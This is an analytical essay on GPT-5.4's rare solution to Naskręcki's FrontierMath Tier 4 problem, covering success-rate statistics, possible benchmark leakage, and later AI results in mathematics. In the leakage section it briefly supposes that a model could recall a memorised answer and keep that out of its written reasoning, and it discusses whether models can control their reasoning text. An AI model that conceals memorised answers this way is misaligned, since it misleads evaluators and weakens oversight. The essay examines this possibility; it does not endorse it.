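| Average | | 61% | 47% |

Chen and colleagues' formula is right on average, but with eleven attempts and k = 10 it can only give 0%, 91% or 100%. The 91% for Naskręcki's problem is therefore a very rough estimate, and the true figure could easily be much lower. The formula works better when its estimates are averaged over many problems.

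*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that an unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k attempts, so pass@100 cannot be estimated without bias from these eleven. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, work around this limit by estimating how success rates vary across a benchmark. They used five attempts per question to predict results for sixty on two measures related to pass@k, and their errors were between a tenth and a half of those from using the observed rates. Epoch AI could try this with its 480 attempts on Tier 4, although the uncertainty would be large. With five attempts at each of 30 problems, Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide.

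### The problem drew notice because it was solved

Epoch AI ran the extra attempts on all of Tier 4, but people wrote about Naskręcki's problem because one attempt at it succeeded. If all eleven had failed, it would have been one of many unsolved problems, and hardly anyone would have asked about its success rate.

This selection makes the observed rate too high on average. If the true rate were 2%, eleven attempts would still produce at least one success about 20% of the time. In those cases, the observed rate would be at least 1/11, more than four times the true rate, and would average 10%, five times the true rate.

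One can allow for the selection by considering only sets of eleven attempts with at least one success. Among these sets, one success is the lowest possible result, and a tiny true success rate would almost always produce it. The lower end of the interval therefore falls to zero, while the upper end falls only from 41% to about 40%.

Results on the rest of Tier 4 are another reason to suspect a lower rate. About 30 of its problems had never been solved before GPT-5.4's release, so the ten additional runs included about 300 attempts at them. Epoch AI reports one new solution from those runs. If each attempt had a 1 in 300 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, and whichever problem was solved would probably have one success in ten or eleven attempts.

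The failed attempts suggest that Naskręcki's problem was more within reach than that. In six of them, GPT-5.4 found at least part of six of the seven steps. We can't calculate a success rate from this, because the missing step may be very hard to find. On balance, the true rate is more likely to be below 9.1% than above it.

Further attempts would give a fairer estimate if they were counted separately from the first eleven. A success rate of 9.1% would produce about nine successes in 100 new attempts on average, and a rate of 2% would produce two.

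### When a rare success is useful

A model that succeeds once in eleven attempts can be very useful if there is a cheap, reliable way to check its answers. Users can run it until an answer passes, which takes eleven attempts on average at this rate. Under Epoch AI's limit of one million tokens, an attempt would cost at most $15 at OpenAI's standard output price, so eleven would cost at most $165. Even at a success rate of 0.23%, it would take about 435 attempts on average, which would cost at most about $6,500. Mathematicians would pay this for the solution to an important open problem if a program could check it.

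For Naskręcki's problem, the only reliable check was the answer key. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a model would get if an oracle that already knew the tests picked the best of k attempts. In their experiments, one version of OpenAI's programming model Codex solved 37.7% of a set of problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to pick a working program, but only 44.5% when they picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability.

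Another way to choose an answer is to take the most common one. This would have failed here, because GPT-5.4 submitted zero twice and the correct integer once. More attempts would not necessarily help. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that if a model's most common answer is wrong, extra attempts only make a vote more likely to choose it. At the observed rates, 110 attempts would produce about 20 zeros and 10 correct answers.

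Voting works much better on questions that models usually get right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models gave 16 responses each to 150 questions. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the responses 43% of the time, but identifying it would have required another method.

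A person choosing among answers to Naskręcki's problem might do better than a simple vote by ignoring zero and looking for a large integer that appears twice. Unrelated mistakes rarely agree on every digit. At a success rate of 1/11, it would take 51 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the correct integer at least twice. The method could still fail if the model made the same mistake in two attempts and submitted the same wrong integer.

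An imperfect check can also help, such as comparing a submitted program's output with brute-force counts in small cases. Some wrong programs would pass, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that such false passes limit what repeated attempts can achieve.

Suppose a check passes every correct answer but also one in ten wrong answers. At a success rate of 1/11, eleven attempts produce on average two answers that pass, one correct and one wrong. Someone who accepts the first answer to pass will therefore be right half the time. If only one in 100 wrong answers passes, they will be right 91% of the time.

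### GPT-5.4's repeated runs on Tier 4

GPT-5.4 (xhigh) solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (38%) across Epoch AI's ten additional runs, only five more than the 13 (27.1%) that OpenAI reports for a single run.

If the model had a 27.1% chance of solving each problem on every run, it would have solved about 46 of the 48 at least once in ten runs. It solved only 18 because the problems differ greatly in difficulty. If it typically solves 13 in one run, ten runs would include about 130 correct answers to these 18 problems, an average success rate of 72%. The model solved most of them fairly reliably and never solved the other 30. Naskręcki's problem, with one success in ten or eleven attempts, is one of the few in between.

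Across all models and runs, the number of Tier 4 problems solved at least once has grown steadily:

| When | Solved at least once, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Before Epoch AI's tests in October 2025 | 8 |
| After those tests | 9 |
| Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January 2026 | 13 |
| After that run | 17 |
| After the GPT-5.4 runs in March 2026 | 20 |

The 20 include all 18 that GPT-5.4 (xhigh) solved in its ten runs, so every other model and run together had added only two.

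Problems that one model has solved also tend to be solvable by the next. In a single run by Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 previously solved problems. Some of those 13 may have been easy for earlier models, so this is only limited evidence about problems solved as rarely as Naskręcki's.

A single run can also miss problems that the model is able to solve. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, once in the web app and once in Epoch's usual harness. Each run solved six problems, and four were the same, so together they solved eight.

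### The predicted ceiling of 2025

In the same month, Epoch AI published a larger study of repeated runs, using GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It ran the model 32 times, at its medium effort setting:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 85 | 101 | 114 | 123 | 130 | 134 |
| Share of 290 | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

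Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer solved problems than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

Epoch AI acknowledged that this did not prove the model had no chance on those problems. If a solution has ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. It will need 709 attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem at least once.

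Epoch AI counted 165 problems, or 57%, that at least one of the models it had tested had solved at least once. It estimated that further runs of the same models would raise this share to no more than 70%.

Newer models soon passed that level. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the corrected benchmark. The 2025 estimate was about the models available then, so this result does not contradict it. Epoch AI had also projected that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026.

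The estimate had a weakness, however, because it assumed that at most 10% of the problems contained errors. When Epoch AI revised the benchmark, it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, together 43% of the original 300. These probably included some of the 125 private problems that no model had solved by October 2025, and a model could have answered those correctly without getting credit. Epoch AI would have to repeat the 32 runs on the corrected problems to find out how much of the ceiling was due to GPT-5 itself.

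## Whether the model could have seen the answer or taken a shortcut

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and an OpenAI model then set a record on it. When Epoch AI reported the March results, it said that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the questions and answers for the other 20. If Naskręcki's problem is one of the 28, OpenAI probably had his written solution months before it released GPT-5.4.

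### What OpenAI has, and what it agreed to

Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's involvement when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, because its contract barred it from doing so without the company's permission. It named OpenAI the following month, when the company unveiled its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, apologised.

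Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms for the easier tiers. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. For a set of about 50 problems, OpenAI gets the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had ordered a further, harder set, and it promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. Naskręcki submitted his problem in May 2025, after that promise, so he presumably knew about OpenAI's funding and access.

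In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu also wrote that the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, and that OpenAI employees had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" test. He wrote this in January 2025, before Tier 4 was complete and more than a year before GPT-5.4.

Outsiders cannot verify a verbal agreement, and this one, as Besiroglu describes it, covers only training. A company can also use a benchmark to pick the best-scoring version of a model, which would raise its scores somewhat even if no version had trained on a solution. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with Tier 4.

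### Which group Naskręcki's problem is in

Garry's List says, without giving a source, that Naskręcki's problem was in the held-out group, so OpenAI couldn't have trained on its solution. Epoch AI's note on the March results doesn't say which group the problem is in, and neither do Naskręcki's report and posts. He calls it one of 48 "undisclosed" problems, but that only means the problems aren't public, and OpenAI has 28 of them.

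The claim may well be true. Of the Tier 4 problems, 42% are held out, including 11 of the 18 that GPT-5.4 Pro solved. These figures don't settle the question, but Epoch AI could do so in one sentence without revealing any mathematics.

### Comparing the two groups

If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions to the 28 shared problems, they should do better on those than on the 20 held-out ones. Three rounds of testing show the opposite:

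| Model | Shared problems solved, of 28 | Held-out problems solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising such a gap would be if the grouping made no difference. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems in total. If one picked 18 of the 48 at random, the chance that exactly 11 would be held-out problems is

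C(20, 11) × C(28, 7) ÷ C(48, 18) ≈ 2.7%

The chance of 11 or more is 3.5%. Gaps in the other direction that are at least as unlikely add 3.3%, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Epoch AI reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

In a test for leakage alone, the shared group would do at least as well as it did about 99% of the time by luck. The comparison therefore gives no support to the idea that OpenAI's access raised the score. Epoch AI had reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.2 Pro in January, reporting "no evidence of over-fitting".

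The January gap has a p-value of about 0.03, so something other than luck may explain the pattern. The held-out problems may be easier for these models. Epoch AI does not explain in its notes how it chose the 20, and nothing suggests it drew them at random. Faulty problems could also have contributed, since the March tests came before the June corrections, but they would have to be very unevenly spread to explain the whole gap. If all 19 faulty problems were private and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of them, about 17 would have to be in the shared group.

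A difference in difficulty could hide some leakage. If GPT-5.4 Pro had solved four of the shared problems without having seen the answers, and three more because it had learned them, it would still have scored 7 out of 28. The score is much stronger evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had memorised the 28 solutions would have solved nearly all of those problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro failed on 21.

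On Tiers 1 to 3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. It solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the 53 whose solutions OpenAI lacks. A difference at least this large would arise by chance roughly one time in five, so it is weak evidence of leakage at best.

None of these figures can clear a single problem. If one of the seven shared problems had leaked, the honest score would have been 6 out of 28, or 21% instead of 25%, and no statistical test could detect the difference. The figures are also for GPT-5.4 Pro, while GPT-5.4 (xhigh) solved Naskręcki's problem, and Epoch AI has not published a split for that model. (Epoch AI very probably supplied the 27.1% that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.4, a share of all 48 problems, since OpenAI has only 28.)

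### What the attempts suggest about a leak

The eleven attempts are better evidence about this problem. A model that had memorised the answer could have submitted it in one line, but GPT-5.4 gave ten wrong answers, and its one correct submission was an algorithm rather than a bare number.

The model could in theory have remembered the number and built a program to produce it. But it would then have had a number to check the program against, and less reason to call the result "our best guess". It would also have had to avoid mentioning the recollection in its written reasoning, and OpenAI's tests found that GPT-5.4 has a low ability to control what appears there.

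The possibility that the model had learned the method is harder to rule out. A model trained on the official solution might recall its decisive idea only occasionally, which would fit one success in eleven. The main evidence against this is that GPT-5.4's solution used less machinery than Naskręcki's, since someone copying a proof usually copies its machinery too. Still, a vague memory that everything cancels at the end could have been enough of a hint, and nobody outside OpenAI can search the training data for such a hint.

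### Earlier conversations with OpenAI's models

Even a held-out problem can reach OpenAI's computers when someone tests one of the company's models on it. Naskręcki reportedly tried his problem on o4-mini-high while writing it. Epoch AI has since tested a series of OpenAI's models on all 48 private problems, typing them into the ChatGPT website for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, the safety document that accompanies the model, the training data include information that users provide. This does not establish that these conversations were among the data, and neither Epoch AI nor Naskręcki has said publicly what privacy settings they used.

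These conversations would have revealed the question, but probably not the answer. No model had solved the problem before March, so the earlier transcripts could contain the answer only if Naskręcki had typed it in himself. A hint is a little more plausible, because some of the authors in Berkeley gave models the first steps of a solution to see whether they could continue. It is not known whether Naskręcki did this.

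### Did the model have access to the internet?

Naskręcki's remark that the model "has access to the internet" conflicts with the prompt that Epoch AI published, which offers no web search.

Most of the evidence supports the prompt. Naskręcki's own report mentions code execution but not web search. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared many runs on the easier tiers and wrote that ChatGPT Agent was the only model with a web search tool. Epoch planned to experiment with adding search to its harness, but its list of changes up to January 2026 doesn't mention adding it. The prompt for the corrected benchmark in June still offers only the same two tools.

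When Epoch AI instead tested GPT-5 Pro and two competitors in web apps in October 2025, it noted that the models could search. But the GPT-5.4 (xhigh) runs almost certainly went through the harness, because 480 attempts would require a lot of typing and copying by hand.

GPT-5.4 might have been able to reach the web through Python, whose standard library can download web pages if the computer running it has an internet connection. Epoch AI does not say in the prompt whether it does. Naskręcki may have meant this kind of access, but more likely he was describing what such models can do in general, since he writes in the same passage that a model "usually has no direct access to the literature". GPT-5.4 probably worked on his problem without the web, but the published record does not quite prove it.

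Epoch AI allows searching on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and looking up papers is a normal part of mathematics, so it would not have been cheating. Searching can affect results, however. In a single run of Tiers 1 to 3, ChatGPT Agent solved 80 problems and GPT-5 solved 85, but after 16 runs ChatGPT Agent had solved 142 and GPT-5 only 130. No other model had solved 14 of the problems that ChatGPT Agent did. Epoch AI attributes this to search, because some of the problems require adapting obscure knowledge.

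If GPT-5.4 had a web connection, it could have read Naskręcki's published papers on related sums, but not the unpublished one behind the problem. The solution would still have been valid, although less of the mathematics might have been the model's own. Epoch AI avoids this uncertainty in its later benchmark of Erdős problems, where it says models have no internet access and get an offline collection of mathematics papers instead.

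### The 2011 preprint

GPT-5.4 Pro apparently took a shortcut on another Tier 4 problem in the same round by using the 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Epoch AI does not say whether the model found the preprint by searching or remembered it from training, so this case does not show whether the model had web access either.

Epoch AI counted the problem as solved, as its rules require. The preprint was public, and using it is different from seeing the answer key. Garry's List calls this "novel literature archaeology" and regards it as a capability in its own right. That is fair, since a mathematician who found a forgotten paper and saw how to apply it would deserve credit. But Naskręcki had set the problem to test a long piece of reasoning, and the model did not have to do all of it. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.4 Pro can reason than a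 solution by the intended route would have been.

An author can vouch that a problem is new only as far as he knows the literature. Naskręcki took his problem from unpublished work, but someone else may have published an equivalent result without his noticing, perhaps in different terminology. His examination of the successful attempt makes it less likely that the model relied on such a result. A solution that depends on someone else's theorem normally has to state it, and he described a pattern and a trick but mentioned no borrowed result.

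### Was the summation trick a shortcut?

The model's method was a shortcut in one sense, since it avoided the most advanced machinery in the field. But Naskręcki said "This isn't a bad hack," in remarks quoted by Garry's List, and called the overall solution very impressive. He also credited the attempt with all seven steps of the official solution, so the model did not skip the mathematics that the problem was meant to test, as GPT-5.4 Pro largely did with the preprint. It found a simpler way to do that mathematics, which mathematicians usually consider a merit.

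Jay Pantone's two problems are a closer comparison, because earlier models solved them with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 may have taken a similar shortcut by noticing the pattern in small cases and extending it to the large one without a proof. With the elliptic curves, someone could notice that the totals for a few small fields fit p³ − p and use that formula for a large p. They would get full credit without knowing about twists, because they would submit the same number as someone who had proved the formula.

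Naskręcki's praise suggests that the model understood more than this, and he is better placed than anyone to recognise a shortcut in his own problem. He may be biased, because a shortcut would mean that his problem had a flaw. But he also designed the problem to stop models like this one, which gave him a strong reason to look for such a flaw.

Without the transcript, other mathematicians cannot check whether the model proved its pattern or only tested it, or whether it cited any papers.

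## What Naskręcki said before and after, and how his forecasts fared

Naskręcki had called AI "a very advanced calculator", but he also predicted, about half a year before GPT-5.4 came out, that AI would soon solve most of the benchmark. Much of the press coverage in March 2026 was nevertheless about his change of mind. NDTV quoted the calculator remark and described him as now "stunned". Garry's List wrote that he had staked his reputation on AI being incapable of deep mathematics, then reversed his position completely.

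### What he said in 2025

The calculator remark comes from a text by Adam Mickiewicz University, which Research in Poland (2025) carried on 29 July. Naskręcki was commenting on early results in which OpenAI's o4-mini had solved 6.3% of the problems (which would be three of the 48 private ones in Tier 4) and other companies' models had solved none at that level. "This shows that AI is still like a very advanced calculator," he said, adding that it did not understand deep mathematics. The university concluded that human expertise was irreplaceable, and Naskręcki encouraged that conclusion by saying that machines could not replace the skills of Polish mathematicians.

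Garry's List also quotes Naskręcki as saying, apparently in the same period, that mathematical reasoning needs "creativity, intuition and the ability to connect seemingly unrelated concepts", and that machines could not yet do this.

In August or September he gave a longer interview to the Polish Press Agency, and Science in Poland published it in English. By then models had solved four of the 50 problems. He expected AI to "saturate" the benchmark, meaning answer most of the problems correctly, in two to three years. He said one could then call such a model "a truly good mathematician".

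He also said that AI was brilliant at combining existing knowledge but "cannot create new concepts", and that no current model would work out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. If models could one day solve everything the problem writers prepared, he said, mathematicians would be left with only "new, crazy mathematical ideas".

The interview is hard to reconcile with the remark about unrelated concepts, since combining existing knowledge often means connecting ideas that seemed unrelated. Naskręcki may have had different kinds of connection in mind, or he may have been revising his view as he used the models. He used them a good deal. Epoch AI engaged him and the mathematician Greta Panova to try out Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. In his 2025 talk slides, *Reasoning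 with AI*, he asked whether computers would soon prove theorems by themselves.

In October 2025 he and Ken Ono published *Mathematical discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, a comment in Nature Physics on how AI tools were changing mathematical research. They discussed the automation of proofs and how AI can support a researcher's creativity, according to Adam Mickiewicz University's *Mathematical discoveries in the age of artificial intelligence*. This suggests that he saw AI as more than a calculator.

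NDTV's statement that Naskręcki had believed "for years" that such tasks were beyond AI doesn't fit what he said in 2025. Garry's List quotes the line about crazy ideas from his Science in Poland interview but leaves out the two-to-three-year forecast he gave in the same interview. GPT-5.4's success was the kind he had forecast, but it came sooner. He was still surprised, and wrote in March that progress had gone "far beyond my expectations from last year".

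### "My personal move 37"

On 5 March 2026 Naskręcki called the solution "my personal move 37 or more". The phrase refers to the second game of a March 2016 match in the board game Go between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. By the program's estimate, a human would choose AlphaGo's 37th move about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals later studied the move to learn from it.

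The comparison with Move 37 fits Naskręcki's experience in that he was an expert watching a machine succeed in an area he knew better than almost anyone. But Move 37 became famous because it did not look like a human move, whereas he wrote that GPT-5.4's solution "feels almost human". Other mathematicians also aren't allowed to see the solution, so they can't learn from it as Go players could from Move 37.

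A result from later in the spring is closer to the original. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve a problem left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Nature (2026) reports that the model's strategy surprised specialists and that Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University compared it to something new in chess.

In the same post, Naskręcki wrote that the model had grasped his idea "on par with the top experts" and that "my singularity has just happened". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. He seems to have meant only a break in his own working life, since he had just said that he was now working on a completely new level.

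His next post on the subject was more cautious. He was struck that the model tried a slightly different tactic each time and reached the critical conclusion only once, which he thought showed "how fragile the reasoning of LLMs still is". He wrote that one solution to a very complicated problem might mark only the frontier of progress, and that a huge pool of questions was still out of reach. Garry's List reproduces this post in full but also says he "didn't retreat into caveats or qualification".

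### What he could infer from eleven attempts

The attempts support the cautious post better than the excited one. GPT-5.4 could produce a complete solution, but it usually didn't. The attempts are weak evidence that it understood his idea as well as a top expert, because in ten of them it failed to work out the cancellation the solution depends on, and no human expert tried the problem under the same conditions for comparison.

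His better evidence for the claim came from everyday use. On the day of the solution, according to Garry's List, he also gave the model another idea he had been developing, and it found a counterexample that would have taken him months to find. Mathematicians can usually check a counterexample quickly, so it is especially useful even when the assistant that found it is unreliable. Naskręcki had also been testing new models for several weeks and "felt this coming". This evidence is anecdotal, since he did not publish a record of when the models wasted his time. But someone who talks to a model about his own research every day can notice abilities that a benchmark cannot measure by checking one final answer.

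Naskręcki said he now worked with the models "on par but being the leader of ideas". In 2025 he had predicted a similar division of labour, in which the machine would do the solving and the mathematician would supply the ideas.

Naskręcki also made a forecast from the single success, writing that in his experience such "early birds" indicate a radical change in quality in the coming versions. Epoch AI had argued similarly in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that if a model can generate the right ideas for a problem at all, a later model is more likely to solve it reliably. There was already some evidence for this in Tier 4. Models had solved eight of its problems at least once before October 2025, and when Epoch AI tested several powerful models that month, it found that they solved all eight again.

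Experience can mislead here, because people remember the early successes that led to further progress and forget those that didn't. A fair test has to include every problem a model had solved by a given date. The Tier 4 scores from the following months come close to such a test.

### Most of the benchmark within a year

When Naskręcki gave his forecast in late summer 2025, two to three years meant the second half of 2027 or 2028. These are some of the leading Tier 4 scores from around then onwards:

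| When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Spring 2026 | Google's team of AI agents | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (corrected version) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% (corrected version) |

Google's system solved 23 of 48 problems, two short of a majority. Epoch AI reported the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, nine or ten months after the forecast. Naskręcki was right about the direction, but he allowed at least twice as much time as AI needed.

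The June corrections made it easier to score well on the benchmark, but his timetable was wrong even allowing for them. Fable 5's score of 88% corresponds to 36 of the 41 private problems left in Tier 4. If the seven problems that Epoch AI removed all counted as failures, it would still have solved 36 of 48, or 75%. Models had solved 20 problems at least once by March, so at least 16 of Fable 5's 36 had not been solved by then. Epoch AI corrected only twelve problems in the tier, so at least four of those 16 were unchanged.

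Other people's forecasts were further off. In its July 2025 text, the university cited Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, as expecting AI to be unable to solve the problems for many years, and Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles, as suggesting that some could take up to 50 years. At the Berkeley meeting, Ono told an interviewer that he hoped AI would score zero on the new problems for quite some time, but doubted it still would in 2030. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, Ono describes a small survey of whether the participants could predict which problems had been hard for models, and says "we're not very good at that".

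The later scores also support the remark about early birds. Fable 5 failed on only five problems, so it must have solved nearly all of those that earlier models had solved at least once, but it also solved most of the others. By September, the newest models could solve almost every problem, so knowing whether a model had solved a particular one in March was little help in predicting whether they could. Naskręcki was right that a radical change was coming, although he could not have known how large it would be from one success on one problem.

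The scores for the whole tier make it very likely that a later model solved Naskręcki's own problem, but they cannot confirm it because they do not show which problems each model solved. If GPT-6 Astra's 98% comes from a single run on the 41 private problems, the model missed exactly one. It therefore solved Naskręcki's problem unless his was the one it missed or Epoch AI had removed his problem in June.

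He had also said that a model that saturated the benchmark would be a truly good mathematician, a claim that is harder to score. In August 2026, two months after Fable 5's result, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) said that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It was written with knowledge of some impressive results, including OpenAI's disproof of the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in May. A much larger result followed in September.

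### Navier–Stokes and a bet

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Engineers and weather forecasters use them every day, but mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found the answer. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the equations as "fatally flawed".

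Naskręcki was at the Economic Forum in Karpacz when the Polish Press Agency asked him about the Navier-Stokes result on 9 September. He called it an absolute breakthrough and said that mathematicians now had a tool for the hardest problems they could imagine. Nauka w Polsce's *Karpacz/ Ekspert o rozwiązaniu problemu Naviera-Stokesa* (2026) reports that he denied this ended the role of mathematicians and thought it was the moment for them to get intensively involved.

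In a longer interview four days later, he described "terrible chaos". Asked whether he had expected the breakthrough so soon, he told Nauka w Polsce that a year earlier he had bet colleagues that the problem would be solved around July 2026, and that he had won. His date was off by about two months. The terms of the bet are not public, so it is weaker evidence of his foresight than a forecast he made in print.

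The bet is also a little odd beside his forecast for FrontierMath. At about the same time, he gave AI two to three years to answer most of a set of benchmark problems, but expected a Millennium Prize Problem to be solved in less than one. The two forecasts are compatible if he expected people to solve the Millennium problem with AI's help. A benchmark attempt also takes far less effort. In 2025 Science in Poland reported a time limit of up to three hours per problem. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for 880,000 hours, equal to nearly 300,000 three-hour attempts. Naskręcki put the cost of training alone at $15 million and compared the undertaking to the Moon landings.

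OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another, so the result does not show that a model can do such work alone. One of the researchers, Dan Roberts, compared this role to a bumblebee's cross-pollination. Other mathematicians had been working on the problem with the help of OpenAI's models, and some people suspected that those mathematicians' ideas had been used to train the model that solved it. OpenAI denied this. Naskręcki had looked at the solutions and found them neither identical nor completely separate. He pointed out that research groups working on the same problem often arrive at similar ideas independently. He considered the result a victory for people working together with a machine.

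### Mathematics that people do not understand

OpenAI published 160 pages for human readers and a computer-checkable version in Lean. Naskręcki told the agency that once the Lean code runs, people only need to check that it states the right theorem. But he said they poorly understood what happens inside the proof and might spend years analyzing it. He expected a flood of AI-written proofs, and asked whether people must understand mathematics to use it, or even develop it themselves. Some of his colleagues were beginning to think that doing mathematics without AI tools would soon make no sense.

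On 16 September he took the question further in a talk at AI Summit PJAIT, an event of the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology. He named the algorithm Daniel and told how it read all the mathematicians' papers in an online archive and then solved a problem that had seemed unsolvable. If AI can finish researchers' work for them, they may start to hide that work, give up language models and talk less to one another.

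WP Tech's *Sztuczna inteligencja a matematycy. Czy grozi nam ponura przyszłość?* (2026) also describes the darkest version of his story, in which AI systems solve problems, publish the proofs and review them without human involvement. People cannot follow the proofs because they do not know the intermediate results, and the number of mathematicians shrinks. Eventually a system mistakes a passage of Homer's *Odyssey* for an equation and builds on it, and nobody notices.

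This last part does not fit well with what he had said about Lean three days before. A proof checker would reject a passage of Homer without any help from a mathematician. But it would accept a definition that fails to capture what people meant, or a correct theorem that nobody needs, and those dangers do grow if no one understands the subject. The fear that researchers will hide their work does not depend on that scenario, because the dispute over Navier–Stokes had already given them a reason to.

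### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from the well-known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part ½. Bernhard Riemann had linked this function to the primes, and the hypothesis, if it is true, determines how accurately a certain formula estimates the number of primes below a given limit. Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

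His Lean code has about 17 million lines. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive guide, lists 175,187 files. Two of them contain the whole claim, with one stating the theorems and the other proving them by citing results from the rest. Nauka w Polsce's *Dowód hipotezy Riemanna uzyskany z pomocą AI przeszedł niezależną weryfikację* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof within a day. Independent programs checked both the steps and the theorem that follows from them.

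In 2025 Naskręcki said that no *current* model would work out how to prove the hypothesis. Taken literally, this was right, but it was a safe claim because it did not cover the following year's models. Alpöge used a version of Claude from more than a year later. As late as August 2026, Anthropic had published an attempt by Claude at the hypothesis, which the essay on Schneier's site treats as an example of both AI's limits and its abilities.

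Naskręcki had, however, used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate a broader claim that AI cannot create new concepts. If the proof contains a new concept, either Claude created it, contrary to his claim, or Alpöge supplied it. If the proof contains no new concept, the claim may still be true, but the Riemann hypothesis was a bad example, because the limit did not stop AI from contributing to the proof. His 2025 view holds fully only if the decisive ideas came from Alpöge, and the public record does not show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

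Tomasz Miller, a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, said in Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz* (2026) that people had yet to work out whether the proof contains new mathematics. Alessandro Masullo had spent almost twelve years on a more general version of the hypothesis, without using AI, and put his 940-page draft online within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* (2026) reports that readers using AI soon found problems in it. Page 522 contains a reminder to state and prove the main theorems. If Masullo can complete the argument, mathematicians will be able to compare the ideas in the two proofs, which might help answer Miller's question.

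On 24 November, Naskręcki commented on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz o dowodzie na hipotezę Riemanna* (2026). He had no doubt that it was correct, and said that traditionally written proofs rarely reach that standard. But it was very hard to understand, and its ideas had not yet sunk in. He had made an interactive map of the Lean code that places related parts close together to help readers navigate it, and was preparing a system for explaining pieces of the proof. He wrote that reading the proof was like watching alien species of animals. In March, by contrast, he had said that GPT-5.4's solution felt almost human. By this description, the Riemann proof fits the term "move 37" better than GPT-5.4's solution does.

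### Can AI invent concepts?

Solving a problem sometimes requires inventing a concept. Around 1830 Évariste Galois explained which polynomial equations one can solve with a formula built from roots. To do so he studied the symmetries among an equation's solutions, which led to the concept of a group. Mathematicians now use groups in subjects that have nothing to do with solving equations. A benchmark can reward a new concept only if a solver needs one to get the answer. Naskręcki praised a pattern and a summation trick in the solution to his problem, not a new concept.

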